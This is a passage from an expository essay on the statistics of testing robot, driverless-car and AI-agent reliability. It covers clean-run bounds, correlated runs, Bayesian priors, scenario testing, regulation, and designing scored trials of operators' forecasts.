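If a system completes n runs without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Supporting a claim of 99.9% reliability at that confidence takes 2,995 clean runs. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n, as a table in *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* shows. Cowling's trial ran each policy ten times at each light level. Even if all ten runs were clean, the failure rate could still be almost 26% at 95% confidence.

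One failure raises the number of runs needed to support 99% from 299 to 473, and two raise it to 628. Testers have to choose the number of runs beforehand, because if they keep correcting small faults and repeating the 299-run test, a robot that stays at a 1% failure rate has a better than even chance of passing at least once in 14 tries.

A test that allows no failures can also reject good systems. A robot that fails in 0.5% of runs, half the permitted rate, would pass the 299-run test only 22% of the time. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives a formula for a test that limits both the chance of rejecting a good system and the chance of passing a bad one. To pass this robot 95% of the time, and a robot at the 1% limit only 5% of the time, testers would need about 3,130 runs and would accept up to about 22 failures.

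### A rate for each condition

Many robots fail far more often than 1% of the time, and their operators need to know the rate itself. If the true success rate is s, the rate measured in n runs will fall within d of it about 95% of the time when

n = 1.96² × s(1 − s) / d²

To measure a rate near 90% to within 5 percentage points, testers need 139 runs. Halving the margin takes four times as many runs. The same calculation applies to the percentage of an operator's forecasts that turn out right.

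Operator B, who gave the delivery robot a 95% chance in clear air and 50% in fog, would need 73 clear runs and 385 foggy ones to estimate each figure to within 5 points. If one run in five is foggy, collecting the foggy runs would take about 1,925 ordinary runs.

The number of test runs grows quickly when conditions combine. Five factors, such as light, surface, slope, load and crowding, with three levels each make 3⁵ = 243 combinations. Showing 99% reliability in every one takes 243 × 299 = 72,657 runs without a failure. At ten minutes a run, one robot working day and night would need about 500 days. If the operator then allowed the robot to work in every combination that passed, some of those permissions would be mistakes. If the true failure rate were 1% everywhere, about 12 of the 243 combinations would pass by luck.

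To find faults with fewer runs, engineers choose runs that together cover every pair of factor levels. For five factors at three levels each, 11 runs are enough. Wiesbrock objects that such a selection cannot support a claim about a rate, because it ignores how often each combination occurs in use. Eleven runs would also be too few to estimate a rate well, even if the mix of combinations matched actual use.

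### Ten sites are not 300 runs

All of these figures assume independent runs. Suppose testers make 300 runs, 30 at each of ten hospitals. If one hospital has a shiny floor that confuses the robot's sensors, many of its 30 runs will fail together, and the thirtieth will add little to what the first few showed. For m sites with k runs each, and a correlation of ρ between runs at the same site, the number of independent runs that would carry the same information is

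effective runs = m × k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of 0.2, the 300 runs are equivalent to 300 / 6.8, or about 44, independent runs. If all of them succeeded, a rough bound on the failure rate at other hospitals would be 6.6% rather than 1%. More runs at the same ten hospitals would hardly help, because they can't be equivalent to more than 10 / 0.2 = 50 independent runs. Spreading the 300 runs over 100 hospitals, with three at each, would be equivalent to about 214.

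Repeated attempts by software agents have the same weakness. Five attempts at each of 165 tasks make 825 attempts, but if attempts at the same task have a correlation of 0.7, they give about as much information as 217 independent ones. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) restricts its method to models that start each task in a new session. An agent with memory or tools breaks the assumption of independence, because an early mistake can affect what follows.

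Testers rarely know the correlation beforehand, and ten sites are too few to measure it well. They can at least report the number of sites, days and software versions along with the number of runs.

### Hundreds of millions of miles

For deaths and disasters, the 3/n rule requires more testing than is practical. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND study, calculates that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse than the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

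That is the best case. If the fleet caused deaths at the same rate as human drivers, testers would need to record about 96 deaths to measure that rate to within 20%, which would take 8.8 billion miles and about 400 years. Injuries are much more common, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that the fleet injures people no more often than human drivers do.

Waymo's 271 million miles come close to the first figure, but that figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths and unchanging software. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

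The argument is older than driverless cars. Regulators have long asked that critical systems on airliners fail catastrophically less than once per billion flying hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even at that rate, 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, so the demand isn't excessive.

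In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how much testing it would take to verify a similar requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. Software that just met this requirement would run for about 10 billion hours, on average, before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of about 114 years for the first failure.

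They also considered whether engineers could extrapolate from the improvement they see as they remove bugs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% over six bugs. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last would take 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that returns diminish because bugs that often cause failures show up early, leaving the ones that rarely do. About a third of the bugs in some large systems caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new bug.

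People sometimes apply this conclusion too broadly. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for a system that acts rarely in use but can be tested quickly. If it receives one input a day in use and testers can run ten a second, testing to the same requirement takes about 16 months. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back after two decades in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, say they never set a fixed limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it.

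They also describe a disagreement about what to do when testing is insufficient. Some engineers reject the use of failure probabilities for design faults and want better working practices instead. Others defend certifying systems without proof on the grounds that proof is impossible. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, also recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate very high reliability. Littlewood and Strigini would rather state the probability honestly, even when it gives little reason for confidence before a system enters service.

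### Starting with a belief

The calculations so far leave out anything testers knew before the first run. Bayesian inference starts from a prior, a statement of how probable each possible failure rate is, and shifts probability towards the rates that best fit the test results. A prior that treats every failure rate as equally likely does not help much. After 299 clean runs, it gives only a 50% chance that the next 299 will also be clean.

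A more favourable prior would reduce the testing needed, but few engineers could defend a precise probability for every possible rate. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) develops a method in which the assessor states only the part of the prior that evidence supports. The method then finds the complete prior that fits this statement and is worst for the claim, and updates it on the test record.

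Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a robot fails in at most 1 in 10,000 runs, and wants to be 95% sure that it fails in at most 1 in 1,000. If the tests are clean, the worst prior puts the 90% at exactly 1 in 10,000 and the other 10% just above 1 in 1,000, where a bad robot is hardest to tell from a good one. After n clean runs,

confidence = 0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.999ⁿ)

An assessor who starts out 90% sure reaches 95% confidence after 830 runs, compared with 2,995 under the 3/n rule, which uses no prior. One who starts out only 50% sure would need 3,270 runs, more than the 3/n rule requires. The saving depends on the initial 90%, so the assessor would have to justify that figure.

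A developer who sells the robot has an obvious interest in setting the prior at 90%. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), Salako and Muhammad suggest basing the prior on independent tests, the quality of the development process and experience with comparable systems, using formal methods for questioning experts. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025), Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues still consider choosing a suitable prior for driverless cars an open problem.

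The method is conservative about the prior, but only within a given statistical model. Salako and Muhammad's 2026 paper shows how much the choice of model can matter, using the example of software that decides whether to interrupt a driverless car. The software can fail by missing a danger or by raising a false alarm. Suppose it fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions. To regain 95% confidence, an assessor who accounts for the two types of failure may need about a thousand times as many further correct decisions as one who only counts failures.

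In one version, the assessor can't rule out that good software of this kind never raises a false alarm, so the worst prior assumes that it never does. Under that prior, a single false alarm proves that the software is not good, and no later success can restore confidence.

If an assessor doubts that runs are independent, a longer clean record can lower confidence. In another of the paper's calculations, the assessor thinks that successes may come in long streaks. As clean runs accumulate, confidence first rises, then falls, and eventually approaches zero, because a very long clean record starts to suggest that the car has stayed in easy conditions. Real assessors would check where the car had been, which the calculation leaves out. Still, the result is a reason to distrust any formula in which another million miles without a failure always adds confidence.

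### The wrong mix

Operators can also get more from existing tests by re-weighting the results to match the operational profile, as the delivery robot's operator could when the foggy season came.

Wiesbrock gives a simple example with software that tells dogs from cats and is supposed to be right 90% of the time in Germany. It recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cat pictures and 100 dog pictures measures

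0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 85% = 94%

and passes it. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs, measures 86% and fails it. Neither has made an error in counting. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the right figure is

4/7 × 95% + 3/7 × 85% = 90.7%

and both testers would get it by re-weighting their own results. But if the buyer runs a kennel where three in four animals are dogs, the German profile is the wrong one. The software will be right only 87.5% of the time there, although the re-weighted test said it would pass.

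Re-weighting also reduces precision, as Wiesbrock warns. The first tester's figure for dogs is based on 100 pictures but now counts for three-sevenths of the total. The margin of error on the 90.7% is about 3.1 points, compared with 1.8 for a thousand pictures in the right proportions. The tester's thousand pictures give only as much precision as about 325 in the right proportions, and they can't show that the software meets the 90% target.

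The method assumes that the profile is right and that every condition in it has some test results. Wiesbrock would handle hidden differences, such as the delivery robot's gravel, by dividing conditions until the failure rate is probably the same throughout each one, but admits that testers can hardly ever do this systematically.

Even a correct average can hide an unacceptable failure rate for one group. Wiesbrock imagines a train that may fail to detect at most one in 100 million people on the track. It misses one in 10 billion light-skinned people and one in 50 million dark-skinned people. If the two groups are equally common, the average is almost exactly at the limit, but the train misses dark-skinned people at twice the permitted rate. Testers therefore have to show the required rate for each group, which again multiplies the number of test runs.

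Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues apply the same idea to language models. A company that mostly wants Python code may see a very different failure rate from a benchmark's, because the benchmark has its own mix of tasks. The researchers' method combines results from related types of task according to the user's profile. It also reports answers for a range of priors, which shows how much they depend on the prior.

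### Testing the hard cases

Ordinary driving is mostly uneventful, so developers of driverless cars prefer to test chosen scenarios, such as a child running into the road. Zhao and colleagues compare this with accumulating miles and find that neither method is always better at removing faults.

Suppose, in their model, that a fault causes 1 failure in 1,000 ordinary runs and occurs in only one of 50 scenarios, and that testers have 1,000 runs. If they draw the runs at random from ordinary use, they have a 37% chance of missing the fault. If they give each scenario 20 runs, their chance of missing it depends on how common the faulty scenario is. If that scenario makes up 0.2% of ordinary use, half of its runs fail, and testers will miss the fault about one time in a million. If it makes up 40% of ordinary use, only 1 in 400 of its runs fails, and they will miss the fault 95% of the time.

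Finding faults is different from estimating how often the car will fail. A team might fix a hundred rare faults and barely change the failure rate. Zhao and colleagues say that current scenario testing has no settled rule for when to stop and does not show how much risk remains.

Simulation can measure a rare failure rate with far fewer trials if testers know how common each scenario is. Importance sampling, a standard technique for simulating rare events, draws dangerous cases far more often than they occur, then gives each one less weight to correct for this. Suppose a child runs into the road on 1 trip in 10,000, and the car fails in 1 in 100 of those cases, or once per million trips. Simulating 100 million random trips would produce about 100 failures, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%. Simulating only trips in which a child runs into the road would produce about as many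 failures in 10,000 trips.

The reduction in testing depends on the estimate that children run out 1 time in 10,000. If they run out three times as often, this failure rate will be three times the estimate, however many simulations the team runs. The result also excludes any danger missing from the simulator.

The simulator may also be wrong. Zhao and colleagues use invented figures to show how to check it. A car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios, or 3.4%, and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones, or 2.25%. The team testing the car wants to be 95% sure that the two estimates agree to within 2 percentage points, but it can be only 83% sure. After the team improves the simulator, it produces 58 near misses in 2,000 runs and passes the check. The team then runs 50,000 simulations and gets a rate between 2.7% and 3.0%.

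That narrow range describes only the simulator. The 500 road scenarios alone are compatible with any rate from about 1.8% to 5.0%, and the check allowed a gap of 2 percentage points. The check hardly works for rare failures, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. If a car crashes once in a million scenarios, 500 road scenarios will almost certainly include no crash, so a simulator that never produces a crash would match them perfectly.

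Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar view in 2011. They argued that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible, so the number of runs mattered less and doubts about the test equipment mattered more. A person or program also has to decide whether each run succeeded. If that judge misses one failure in ten, a million more runs won't reveal that error rate.

### After an update

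Salako and Muhammad say that their 2026 results hold only between significant software updates or changes in the operating environment. A fleet that gets new software every few weeks would therefore have very little time to collect evidence.

Several attempts to carry evidence across an update generally require assessors to state how confident they are that the new version is no worse than the old. Suppose they are 95% sure that the old version fails in at most 1 in 1,000 runs, and 90% sure that the update made nothing worse. The chance that at least one of these beliefs is wrong is at most 15%, so they can be at least 85% sure that the new version also meets the limit.

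By the same conservative calculation as before, 302 clean runs of the new version would make the assessors 95% sure that it fails in at most 1 in 200 runs. Without the earlier evidence, they would need 598. However, no number of clean runs would raise their confidence in the original limit of 1 in 1,000. Under the worst prior, a good version fails at exactly that rate and a bad one at a rate only just above it, so testing can't distinguish them.

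The 90% is the weak point because it is an opinion. Waymo's school-bus defect was introduced by a software update, and the company's engineers presumably did not expect the new version to be worse. A company with a long history of updates could instead use the fraction that introduced a serious fault. It could also release the new version to a few vehicles first, as Salako and Muhammad mention, so that a mistake about the update would do less harm while evidence accumulates.

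### What hundreds, thousands and millions of runs can show

The table assumes independent runs of one software version in the mix of conditions where operators will use it.

| Runs | Failure rate that a clean record rules out, with 95% confidence | Margin of error on a success rate near 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 1 in 10 or more | 10.7 points |
| 300 | 1 in 100 or more | 3.4 points |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 or more | 1.1 points |
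| 3 million | 1 in a million or more | 0.03 points |

With a few hundred runs, a hospital could show that the robot is 99% reliable on average, or measure its success rate to within about 5 percentage points in two or three conditions. It couldn't do both for each ward. With a few thousand runs, a developer could show 99.9% reliability on average, or 99% in each of ten conditions.

Three million clean runs would support a failure rate below one in a million for a single fixed mix. Spread evenly over the 243 combinations, they would support a rate below about 1 in 4,100 for each. A claim of one failure in a billion would need three billion clean runs, or would have to rest mostly on a prior belief or a simulator.

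Only large fleets can make millions of physical runs. At ten minutes a run, one robot would need 57 years to make three million. A hundred robots would need about seven months, and their software would have to stay unchanged throughout. Software agents can make that many runs much sooner, but they usually repeat the same few hundred tasks with simulated customers, so three million runs could test only a few hundred situations.

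## How operators' forecasts should be tested and reported

Most rules for learning-based systems require evidence about the system, but few require evidence that the people who use it can predict what it will do. For example, 300 runs without a failure would show a hospital that its delivery robot rarely fails, but not whether the porters can tell beforehand which runs are likely to fail, because nobody asked them to make predictions.

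### What the rules ask for

The European Union's AI Act regulates what developers must tell operators, whom it calls deployers. For high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, policing or medical devices, Article 15 requires the instructions for use to declare accuracy levels and metrics. Under Article 13, the instructions must also give the accuracy a deployer can expect and "any known and foreseeable circumstances that may have an impact on" that accuracy.

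A manual for the delivery robot could arguably meet both duties by declaring a success rate of 86% and warning that fog may lower it. Readers would not learn that the rate falls to 50% in fog. Article 13 calls for separate performance figures only for particular groups of people, and only "when appropriate". The Act also doesn't specify a metric, and leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (2025), a paper by the Brussels think tank CERRE on the open questions in these two articles, attributes much of the difficulty to the range of techniques and uses that the Act covers.

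The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the developer of a high-risk system to enable the people who oversee it "to properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system and to watch for unexpected performance. The article does not require any check that they understand it, though asking them for forecasts would be an obvious one. A company would learn little by only asking its staff whether they understood the system, since the people in Schuff and colleagues' experiment felt fairly sure of a program they predicted badly.

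None of these duties applies yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, they start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, cites late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities as reasons for these dates. It also requires companies only to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, where previously they had to ensure it. The Act does not cover military systems.

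The Pentagon's manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems (DoD, 2024) comes closest to requiring that operators be able to predict a system's behavior. It directs test agencies to evaluate how far "the user can predict and interpret actions" of a system. The evaluation must cover the whole operating envelope and also what happens when the system leaves it, which is when operators most need to have anticipated problems. But the manual doesn't specify how to measure prediction or what result would pass, so an agency could presumably satisfy it with a questionnaire. It also excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test methods mature, so most of today's software agents fall outside it.

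Rules for driverless vehicles rely on the safety case, a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. Japan's representative had explained in March that the drafts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service than "on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria", according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of one of the drafts, adds that manufacturers must report safety-relevant events to the authorities and describe the conditions in which the system is meant to operate. The January draft required the system to be as safe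 as a "competent and careful human driver", as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* reports.

The company that decides whether to send a fleet of self-driving cars out in a storm may not be the one that built them. In October, according to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission proposed amendments that would make operators responsible for operation and manufacturers responsible for design, and would require a recovery plan for failures of a whole fleet. This split would settle who has to make the forecast but would not set a standard for its accuracy.

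UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, also requires a safety case and an independent assessor to examine it. It sets no required success rate and does not prescribe a scored test of operators' forecasts, though a developer can include such a test in the safety case. If the safety case assumes that operators will keep the robot off ramps it cannot climb, it needs evidence that they can recognise those ramps, as it does for its other claims.

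### Setting up the trial

Organisers can borrow most of the design for a trial of operators' forecasts from other fields. They must first define success. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a reliability claim is meaningful only with a definition of failure, a specified operating envelope and documented evidence. They would count unacceptable conduct as failure even when the result is right. By that standard, a delivery robot that brings lunch on time but forces open a fire door has failed, and the porters should know that before they forecast. Success for this robot might mean delivering the load undamaged within ten minutes, without human help and without touching anyone.

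The organisers also have to list what the porters may know. The list might include the manual, the route, the load and the weather, but not the developer's logs or other porters' answers. If the robot displays its own estimate, the organisers could show it in a random half of the runs to measure whether it helps. They could score that estimate alongside the porters' forecasts, using the formulas that Rabanser and colleagues apply to software agents' stated confidence. Porters must give their forecasts while they can still cancel the run, because an estimate made when the robot is halfway up the ramp doesn't test whether they can predict the outcome in time to cancel.

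The forecasters should be people who will use the system, with the training they would normally get. Developers are unsuitable because they know too much about the robot and don't know the building well enough. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) has recommended that the Pentagon revise its policies to require ongoing input from end users in weapons testing. CNAS (2025) warns that technical measures of a military AI system "may not correlate directly to operational performance". Choosing porters at random would be better than taking volunteers, because porters who already get on well with the robot may be more likely to volunteer.

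Everyone should write down a probability before each run, and the organisers should publish the scoring method before the first one. Popowski and colleagues registered their experiment in advance. Geopolitical forecasting tournaments have worked this way for longer. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency for American intelligence services, had thousands of volunteers assign probabilities to answers to questions about world events, then scored them with the Brier score once the answers were known. Because the forecasts were already recorded, forecasters could not claim afterwards to have predicted something they had not.

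The tournaments had an advantage over a trial with robots because the forecasts did not affect whether the events happened. A porter who expects a failure will normally cancel the run. If porters cancel every run they rate below 60%, nobody will find out whether those low ratings were right. The trial runs therefore have to go ahead whatever the porters forecast, with dummy loads and cleared corridors where a failure could hurt someone. The porters can separately record whether they would have sent the robot. That record would show whether good probabilities lead to good decisions, which Conlon and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt.

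### Holding out whole conditions

Suppose the organisers collect 1,000 runs, let the porters study 800 and test them on the other 200, chosen at random. The test runs will come from the same conditions as the runs the porters studied. Porters who remember that the robot struggles in fog will do well, but the result won't measure how well they forecast its behaviour in a condition they have never seen. To measure that, the organisers have to keep every run in some condition, such as wet ramps, out of both the robot's training and the porters' instruction.

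DoD already requires something similar for testing the systems themselves. Its independent test data must not share any examples with the training data, must stay hidden from the developers, and should include new examples from outside the training conditions. A trial of operators' forecasts would have to hide the same data from the operators.

Forecasts can be less accurate when they are tested in a new place. Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested software that warns doctors of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The developer had reported discrimination scores of 0.76 to 0.83, but at the University of Michigan's hospitals the score was 0.63, and the software missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis. People who have learned how a robot behaves in one building could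 similarly lose accuracy when they predict its behavior in another.

How the organisers choose the held-out conditions matters as much as how many they choose. If the developer picks them, they may be easy. It is fairer to have people who know the sites write a long list, then draw conditions from it at random. Operators should know that something unfamiliar will come up, but not what. For a software agent, the list might include a renamed database field, an hour-long outage and a customer who changes their mind halfway through. A message planted by an attacker belongs in a separate test, because attackers choose what to do deliberately.

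These choices are a good reason for outsiders to run the trial. Wong and colleagues had no part in making the sepsis software. The Pentagon's manual provides for a "trusted agent" to help testers maintain test data and withhold it from developers. This agent could also hold the list of conditions and the sealed forecasts.

### What the operators have to beat

A Brier score of 0.09 may be excellent or worthless, depending on how hard the runs were. Weather forecasters deal with this by comparing a forecast with the long-run average for the place and season. The usual measure is

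skill = 1 − (operators' Brier score / reference Brier score)

which is 1 for perfect foresight, 0 for a forecaster no better than the reference and negative for a worse one. With operator A's constant 86% as the reference, operator B's skill was about 27%.

A second reference should be a simple table of the success rate in each condition that earlier tests covered, which is all that operator B used. If trained porters cannot forecast more accurately than the table, the hospital could give porters the table on a card instead of training them. Simple references can be hard to beat, as OpenAI's replay forecasts for GPT-5.4 showed. Both references must use figures from before the trial, since an average calculated from the trial's own results would include information that the forecasters did not have.

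Some porters will want to refuse to forecast in conditions they do not understand. That is often sensible, and Pan and colleagues count it as reliable behaviour when an AI system stops and refers a doubtful case to a person. It can also flatter a score. If operator B refused to forecast every foggy run, B's score on the remaining runs would be 0.0475, almost half the earlier figure, although B had learned nothing new. The report should therefore give the share of runs refused, and a second score in which the overall average replaces each missing forecast. For B that score would be

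0.8 × 0.0475 + 0.2 × 0.3796 = 0.114

which is barely better than operator A's.

### Two thousand forecasts, 200 results

If ten porters each forecast the same 200 runs from the same briefing, the organisers have 2,000 forecasts but only 200 results. A margin of error calculated as if there were 2,000 results would be too small.

If all ten porters check the weather and give exactly operator B's figures, their forecasts beat the constant 86% by an average of 0.032. This advantage varies between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.17, because B does much better than A when the robot fails in fog and worse when it succeeds there. Treating the 2,000 forecasts as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.025 to 0.040, but this counts each run's result ten times. The correct sample size is 200 runs, which gives an interval of 0.009 to 0.056, about three times as wide.

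Real porters will disagree somewhat. If their scores on the same run have a correlation of 0.8, the formula for runs at the same site gives

2,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.8) = 244

independent forecasts, and no number of extra porters could raise this above 250. High correlations are likely, partly because all the porters face the same lucky or unlucky result and partly because they learned from the same manual. Pan and colleagues cite a similar problem among AI agents, where several copies of one model tend to fail together.

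The runs may not be independent either. If the organisers made 20 runs at each of ten hospitals, and results within a hospital had a correlation of only 0.1, the 200 runs would give about as much information as 69 independent ones. The interval would then be −0.008 to 0.073, which includes zero, so the trial could no longer show that the porters did better than someone who always states the average.

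Extra porters are still useful because a hospital usually wants to know how well its staff in general can forecast, including people who were not in the trial. Ten porters are a small sample of that staff, and more runs will not reduce the resulting uncertainty. The analysis has to allow for variation between porters and between sites, for example by repeatedly resampling porters and sites, keeping each one's data together, and measuring how much the score changes.

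### An example of a report

In this invented example, ten porters forecast 200 runs, 40 of them on wet ramps, which they had never seen the robot attempt. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that the runs are independent and that all the porters gave the same forecast in each condition.

| | Clear air | Fog | Wet ramps (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Porters' forecast | 95% | 55% | 75% |
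| Observed success rate | 95% | 50% | 40% |
| Porters' Brier score (95% interval) | 0.048 (0.009 to 0.086) | 0.253 (0.240 to 0.265) | 0.363 (0.29 to 0.44) |
| Brier score for always saying 86% | 0.056 | 0.380 | 0.452 |
| Brier score for the table of conditions | 0.048 | 0.250 | 0.452 |

In clear air and fog, the porters' forecasts were no better than the table's. The table has no entry for wet ramps, so it uses the average of 86%, and the porters did better than that. They expected wet ramps to be harder but far underestimated how much harder, and they would have scored better by saying 50% every time.

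The discrimination score over all 200 runs is 0.78, which seems respectable, but it does not reflect the 35-point error on wet ramps. Neither does the score for the table of conditions, which is the same because the table ranks the three conditions in the same order. TRIPOD, a reporting checklist for medical prediction models, includes both calibration and discrimination, with confidence intervals, and this report should include both too.

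A single score for all 200 runs would mean little, because wet ramps made up a fifth of the trial and may be far rarer in use. If the organisers want an overall figure, they should weight each condition by how often it occurs in use and report the worst condition's score beside the total. With twenty conditions instead of three, the worst score would probably be partly due to chance, so it would be worth repeating that condition before relying on the exact number.

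These results would support a claim such as the following:

> Ten trained porters were told the route, load and weather, and forecast whether the robot (software version 4.2) would deliver within ten minutes without help or contact. In clear air and fog, their forecasts were within 5 percentage points of the observed success rates, though the observed rates in fog are uncertain by up to 12 points. On wet ramps, which were new to them, the porters overestimated success by 35 points (95% interval 20 to 49). They never declined to make a forecast.

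The trial's results would not support the claim that "hospital staff can predict this robot's behaviour in new conditions", because the trial had only one new condition and the porters' forecasts for it were poor. The trial also provides no evidence of how well they would forecast injuries, because even 200 runs without an injury are compatible with an injury rate of one in every 67 runs. An honest report would add that the porters have now seen the robot on wet ramps and should forecast better there next time, although nobody has tested this.

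### When the claim expires

A claim about how version 4.2 of a system behaves does not show how version 4.3 will behave. Pan and colleagues write that evidence "expires when the model, corpus, or tool chain changes", and for software agents they add changes to the prompt, permission policy or workflow. They recommend that the company document each change and retest the parts it affects. An operator's experience also goes out of date when the system changes. People who had watched Waymo's cars stop for school buses all summer would have expected them to keep stopping after the faulty update.

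The rules already have places for such a date. Article 13 requires instructions to state the system's expected lifetime, its maintenance needs, including software updates, and any changes the developer planned at the first assessment. The Pentagon's manual requires programme managers to set criteria that will trigger new operational testing after a system enters service. A forecast claim could lapse on the same triggers, and also when the operators change, because it covers them as well as the system. New staff, a rewritten manual or a move from hospital corridors to city pavements would all count as triggers.

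Taken strictly, this would leave many software agents with no valid claim, because their suppliers update them faster than anyone could repeat the trial. A shorter retest helps only a little, because fifty runs measure a success rate near 86% to within about 10 points, which is enough to detect a large drop but not a fall to 80%. More practically, operators could keep recording a probability before each ordinary job, so that the supplier can compare scores before and after every update. That record will lack the jobs that operators cancelled, so the company would have to choose a few of the safe ones at random and let them go ahead.

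### Cost, secrecy and learning the test

Asking operators for a forecast before each run adds little to the cost of testing, since most developers already make far more runs than this test needs. For the delivery robot, 200 runs of ten minutes take about 33 hours, and 2,000 forecasts of a minute each take another 33 hours of the porters' time. The held-out conditions and the independent organisers are more expensive.

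The objection is stronger for weapons, where one run may destroy a costly missile. Under its manual, the Pentagon relies partly on simulation for rare and dangerous conditions. Operators could forecast simulated runs too, but the trial would then measure how well they predict the simulator. They could also forecast recorded trials whose results they have not seen, though these would include only conditions that somebody had already tried. Neither method fully replaces live trials, and an armed force that can afford only twenty live firings should say so and accept the resulting wide interval.

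The objection about secrecy is harder to answer. An army that published the condition in which its operators' forecasts did worst would show the enemy where to attack, and a company might reveal a weakness to its competitors or its customers' lawyers. A trusted third party could keep the conditions confidential and publish only the scores, the number of runs and conditions, the share of refusals and the expiry terms. The operators would still need to see the full results, since a porter who does not know about the wet ramps gains nothing from the trial. But outsiders would have to trust that the hidden conditions were realistic, which a sceptic would want to check. Civilian operators have much less excuse for secrecy, and the public has at least as strong an interest as any competitor in knowing the worst condition.

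Operators may also become familiar with the test conditions. Some of this is useful, because a porter who has learned to expect trouble on wet ramps does the job better. It becomes a problem only if the organisers keep reporting wet ramps as a new condition. To avoid this, they can withhold results until the trial is over, retire each held-out condition after use and draw new ones from the list. Under the Pentagon's manual, independent test data is likewise expected to grow over time. The list of plausible conditions will eventually run short, but by then the operators will have practised on most of the conditions anyone could think of.

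The Brier score normally rewards honest probabilities, but not if only the best of ten porters wins a bonus. Each porter then has a reason to exaggerate, because a cautious and accurate forecaster will usually lose to someone who said 100% or 0% and got lucky. A hospital that wants honest probabilities should pay each porter according to their own score, or not pay for scores at all.
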